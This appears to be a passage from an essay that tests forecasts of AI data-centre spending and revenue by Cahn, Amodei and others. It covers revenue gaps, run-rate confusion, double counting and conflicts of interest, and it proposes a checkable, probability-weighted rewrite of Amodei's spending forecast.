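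The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because buildings last longer than chips. If half the money were spent on buildings and power equipment that lasted 15 years, and the chips lasted five, the middle figure would fall from $300 billion a year to $200 billion. But the calculation includes no return for investors. If they required 10% a year, the $300 billion would rise to about $400 billion.

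Revenue may also fall as the chips age. In 2024 Cahn pointed out that Nvidia's next chip would offer 2.5 times the performance at a 25% higher price, so the same performance would cost half as much. If a chip's revenue fell by 30% a year, 2026's equipment would have to bring in about $540 billion in its first year to earn $1.5 trillion over five years.

People often mistake Cahn's lifetime totals for yearly ones. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race*, for example, describes the $600 billion as annual revenue. The lifetime and yearly totals are equal only after spending has stayed level for as long as the equipment lasts. If companies spent $750 billion every year and replaced equipment after five years, they would always be running five years' worth of purchases. Each year's purchases would need $300 billion in revenue a year, for a yearly total of $1.5 trillion, the same amount that one year's purchases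 would need over their lifetime.

The industry hasn't reached that point, because most of its equipment is new. The five largest American spenders invested about $1.36 trillion from 2024 to 2026. Covering that cost over five years at a 50% margin requires about $545 billion in revenue a year. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $118 billion a year. That figure excludes other AI companies and the advertising that AI helps Google and Meta sell, but the gap is still large.

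Cahn's $200 billion and $600 billion figures are conditions for making a profit, so they can't be checked as forecasts on their own. His predictions about chip demand are easier to check. In June 2024 he thought the chip shortage was over and expected Nvidia's next chip to bring a "final surge" in demand. His own totals imply that Nvidia's yearly sales of these chips have since grown from about $150 billion to $375 billion, and Anthropic was paying extra for computing power at short notice in 2026. A glut could still come, but investors who waited for one in 2024 missed at least two years of growth.

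### Whether only general AI could pay for it

In 2025, Cahn wrote in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. Companies were then discussing data centres that would use 100 or even 250 gigawatts. Cahn thought progress was slowing and that spending implied a much higher chance of general AI than scientists themselves gave it.

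His own method gives a rough test. Amodei estimates that a gigawatt of computing costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At a 50% margin, 100 gigawatts would need revenue of $2 trillion to $3 trillion a year, and 250 gigawatts would need $5 trillion to $7.5 trillion. If sellers charged half the wage, AI would have to do 8% to 12% of the world's paid work to support 100 gigawatts, and 20% to 30% to support 250. The smaller plan might be possible with AI that was excellent at a few kinds of office work, but the larger one would take something much closer to general AI. If sellers charged 3 cents for each dollar of labour, even the smaller plan would require AI to do more work than the world's entire wage bill covers.

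But AI companies can earn money without replacing labour. The technology analyst Benedict Evans expects AI to change advertising, search and software whether or not anyone builds a general AI, and he notes that the oil and gas industry spends $600 billion a year on extraction (Milmo, *'We could hit a wall'*). Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm a16z replied similarly to Cahn's first article that businesses could spread $50 billion of chips over $5 trillion of yearly spending on information technology, or 1% of that budget (Ben's Bites' *a16z investor*). This argument is weaker now, because chips at $375 billion would be 7.5% of the same budget and whole data centres would be 15%.

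Cahn had become more optimistic about revenue by July 2026. He wrote that AI coding offered a clearer way to earn back the spending, and that Anthropic's growth deserved "awe".

### Amodei's several trillion dollars a year

Amodei made his forecast when Patel asked why a company that expected AI as capable as "a country of geniuses" within a few years was not buying far more computing. He replied that the industry as a whole was doing so. He said it was building 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and that this figure would roughly triple each year, to 30 to 40 gigawatts in 2027, 100 in 2028 and 300 in 2029. He concluded that, at $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, the industry would be spending "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029".

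The answer depends on what one counts:

| What counts as spending in 2028 | Amount |
|---|---|
| One year's cost of the 100 gigawatts built that year | $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion |
| One year's cost of everything built since 2026 | $1.4 trillion to $2.3 trillion |
| Five-year contracts for the 100 gigawatts built that year | $5 trillion to $7.5 trillion |

The first good test will come in 2027. Moody's expects the largest companies' capital expenditure to grow by at least a quarter that year. Tripling construction with a quarter more money would require the cost per gigawatt to fall by more than half, but Cahn reports that construction costs are rising. Either Moody's forecast is much too low or Amodei's is too high. Analysts' forecasts have often been too low. Morgan Stanley's estimate of $2.9 trillion for data centres up to 2028, which Milmo cites, already looks small beside $1.75 trillion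 for a few American companies in 2026 and 2027.

Amodei also found it hard to imagine that AI would not bring in trillions of dollars of revenue before 2030. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue would have to roughly double each year to reach even $1 trillion by the end of 2029. Their revenue has recently grown faster than that, but doubling is much harder at their current size.

Yet Amodei would not borrow as if his forecast were certain. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that trend continued, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. But the company would have to order computing in advance, perhaps $1 trillion a year for five years, and would go bankrupt if revenue came to only $800 billion. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic's plans as cautious compared with those of the largest technology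 companies.

Patel objected that a country of geniuses would be worth $5 trillion of computing even if no existing company wanted to hire them, since they could start their own companies or do AI research. Amodei answered that buying $1 trillion of computing a year instead of $300 billion would bring some gain, but that a company could go bankrupt if its forecast was wrong by only a year. He added that an order of $10 trillion starting in mid-2027 was impossible because the world couldn't produce that much. He was fairly sure the technology would arrive within a few years, but thought the trillions in revenue might take another one or two years, or five at the very most. A demonstration of the technology would therefore still leave the timing of the revenue uncertain.

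### Why these forecasts are hard to check

Some of the forecasts depend on the arrival of general AI, an event that nobody has defined. If spending reaches $3 trillion, Cahn's supporters can say that general AI arrived if investors make money and that it didn't if they lose money. Aschenbrenner's condition was better because he gave a figure, $100 billion of revenue, although he didn't specify how to separate AI revenue from a technology company's other sales.

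Annual revenue and run rate are easy to confuse. StrictlyVC, a newsletter on venture capital, notes that OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion in 2025 but had announced a run rate of $20 billion that November. Comparing the run rate with the year's costs would have overstated revenue by about half. The difference is even larger at Anthropic, which had revenue of about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, while its third-quarter sales implied $68 billion a year. Reports of quarterly revenue have been more reliable. Before Anthropic filed its figures, A Letter a Day, another newsletter, gave revenue of $4.8 billion for the first quarter and expected $10.9 billion for the second. The filed figures were $4.7 billion and $11.6 billion.

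Adding up AI companies' revenue can count the same money several times. Suppose a law firm pays an AI company $100, the AI company pays a cloud company $60 for computing, and the cloud company spends $30 on chips. Their sales total $190, but the law firm has spent only $100. Cahn's method avoids this in principle by counting only what final customers pay, but his list of assumed revenue in 2023 included $5 billion for Oracle, which rents computers to other AI companies. Circular financing makes the problem worse, because some of the final customer's money may have come from the supplier.

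Spending plans are just as hard to check. A five-year contract can appear as a commitment in one article and as investment in another, and companies keep many of the terms private. High spending also doesn't prove that the data centres are finished. In December 2025, Cahn's *AI in 2026* predicted that many data centres would fall behind schedule in 2026. Cahn acknowledged in July that capital expenditure had since sped up, but companies can spend more and still finish late. Physical plans sometimes provide a better check. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach tests the claim that natural gas would power the largest AI data centres by looking at gas projects, including ten plants that Meta ordered for a site in Louisiana.

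Most of these forecasters also had money at stake. Aschenbrenner invests in AI, and Amodei's company sold shares nine months after his interview. Cahn's firm invests in start-ups, which he expected to benefit from cheap computing if too many companies bought chips. These interests are a reason to trust the forecasters' reported figures more than their predictions, although they could bias them in different directions and don't make any of them wrong.

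A forecast of investment can also help bring about that investment. An investor who believes spending will reach $8 trillion has reason to buy shares in chip makers, and higher share prices make it easier for the industry to raise money. Revenue forecasts are a better test because they come true only if customers find the product worth paying for.

### A forecast that could be checked

A checkable forecast names a published figure, the companies it covers and a single date. It also gives a probability, so that people can compare the forecaster's record with others'. If the forecast depends on an event, that event must be as easy to verify as the outcome. According to StrictlyVC, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, notes that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all expect much faster growth in free cash flow in 2028. That prediction comes close to being checkable in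 this sense, because the companies' accounts will show whether the growth happened.

Amodei's forecast could be rewritten like this:

> In the four quarters ending closest to December 2029, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle will report combined capital expenditure of at least $2 trillion. The probability is 70% if an AI system has completed at least 90% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2027, and 30% if none has.

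Amodei gave no probabilities, so these are only examples. The new version leaves out private and foreign companies and counts capital expenditure instead of the yearly cost of computing, but anyone could check it from public filings. It also replaces "2028 or 2029" with one year and uses the smallest amount that "multiple trillions" could mean.

The test score stands in for a demonstration. The best score in November 2026 was 41.3%, so 90% would be a large advance, but only on freelance projects done on a computer. The gap between 70% and 30% shows how much difference the forecaster expects the advance to make.

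A common score for such a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 70% chance of spending reaching $2 trillion would score 0.09 if it did and 0.49 if it fell short. But only one of the two conditions will come true, so a single forecast can never show what would have happened without the advance. Forecasters would have to make similar pairs of predictions for many milestones, and even then, spending might rise after an advance for some other reason.
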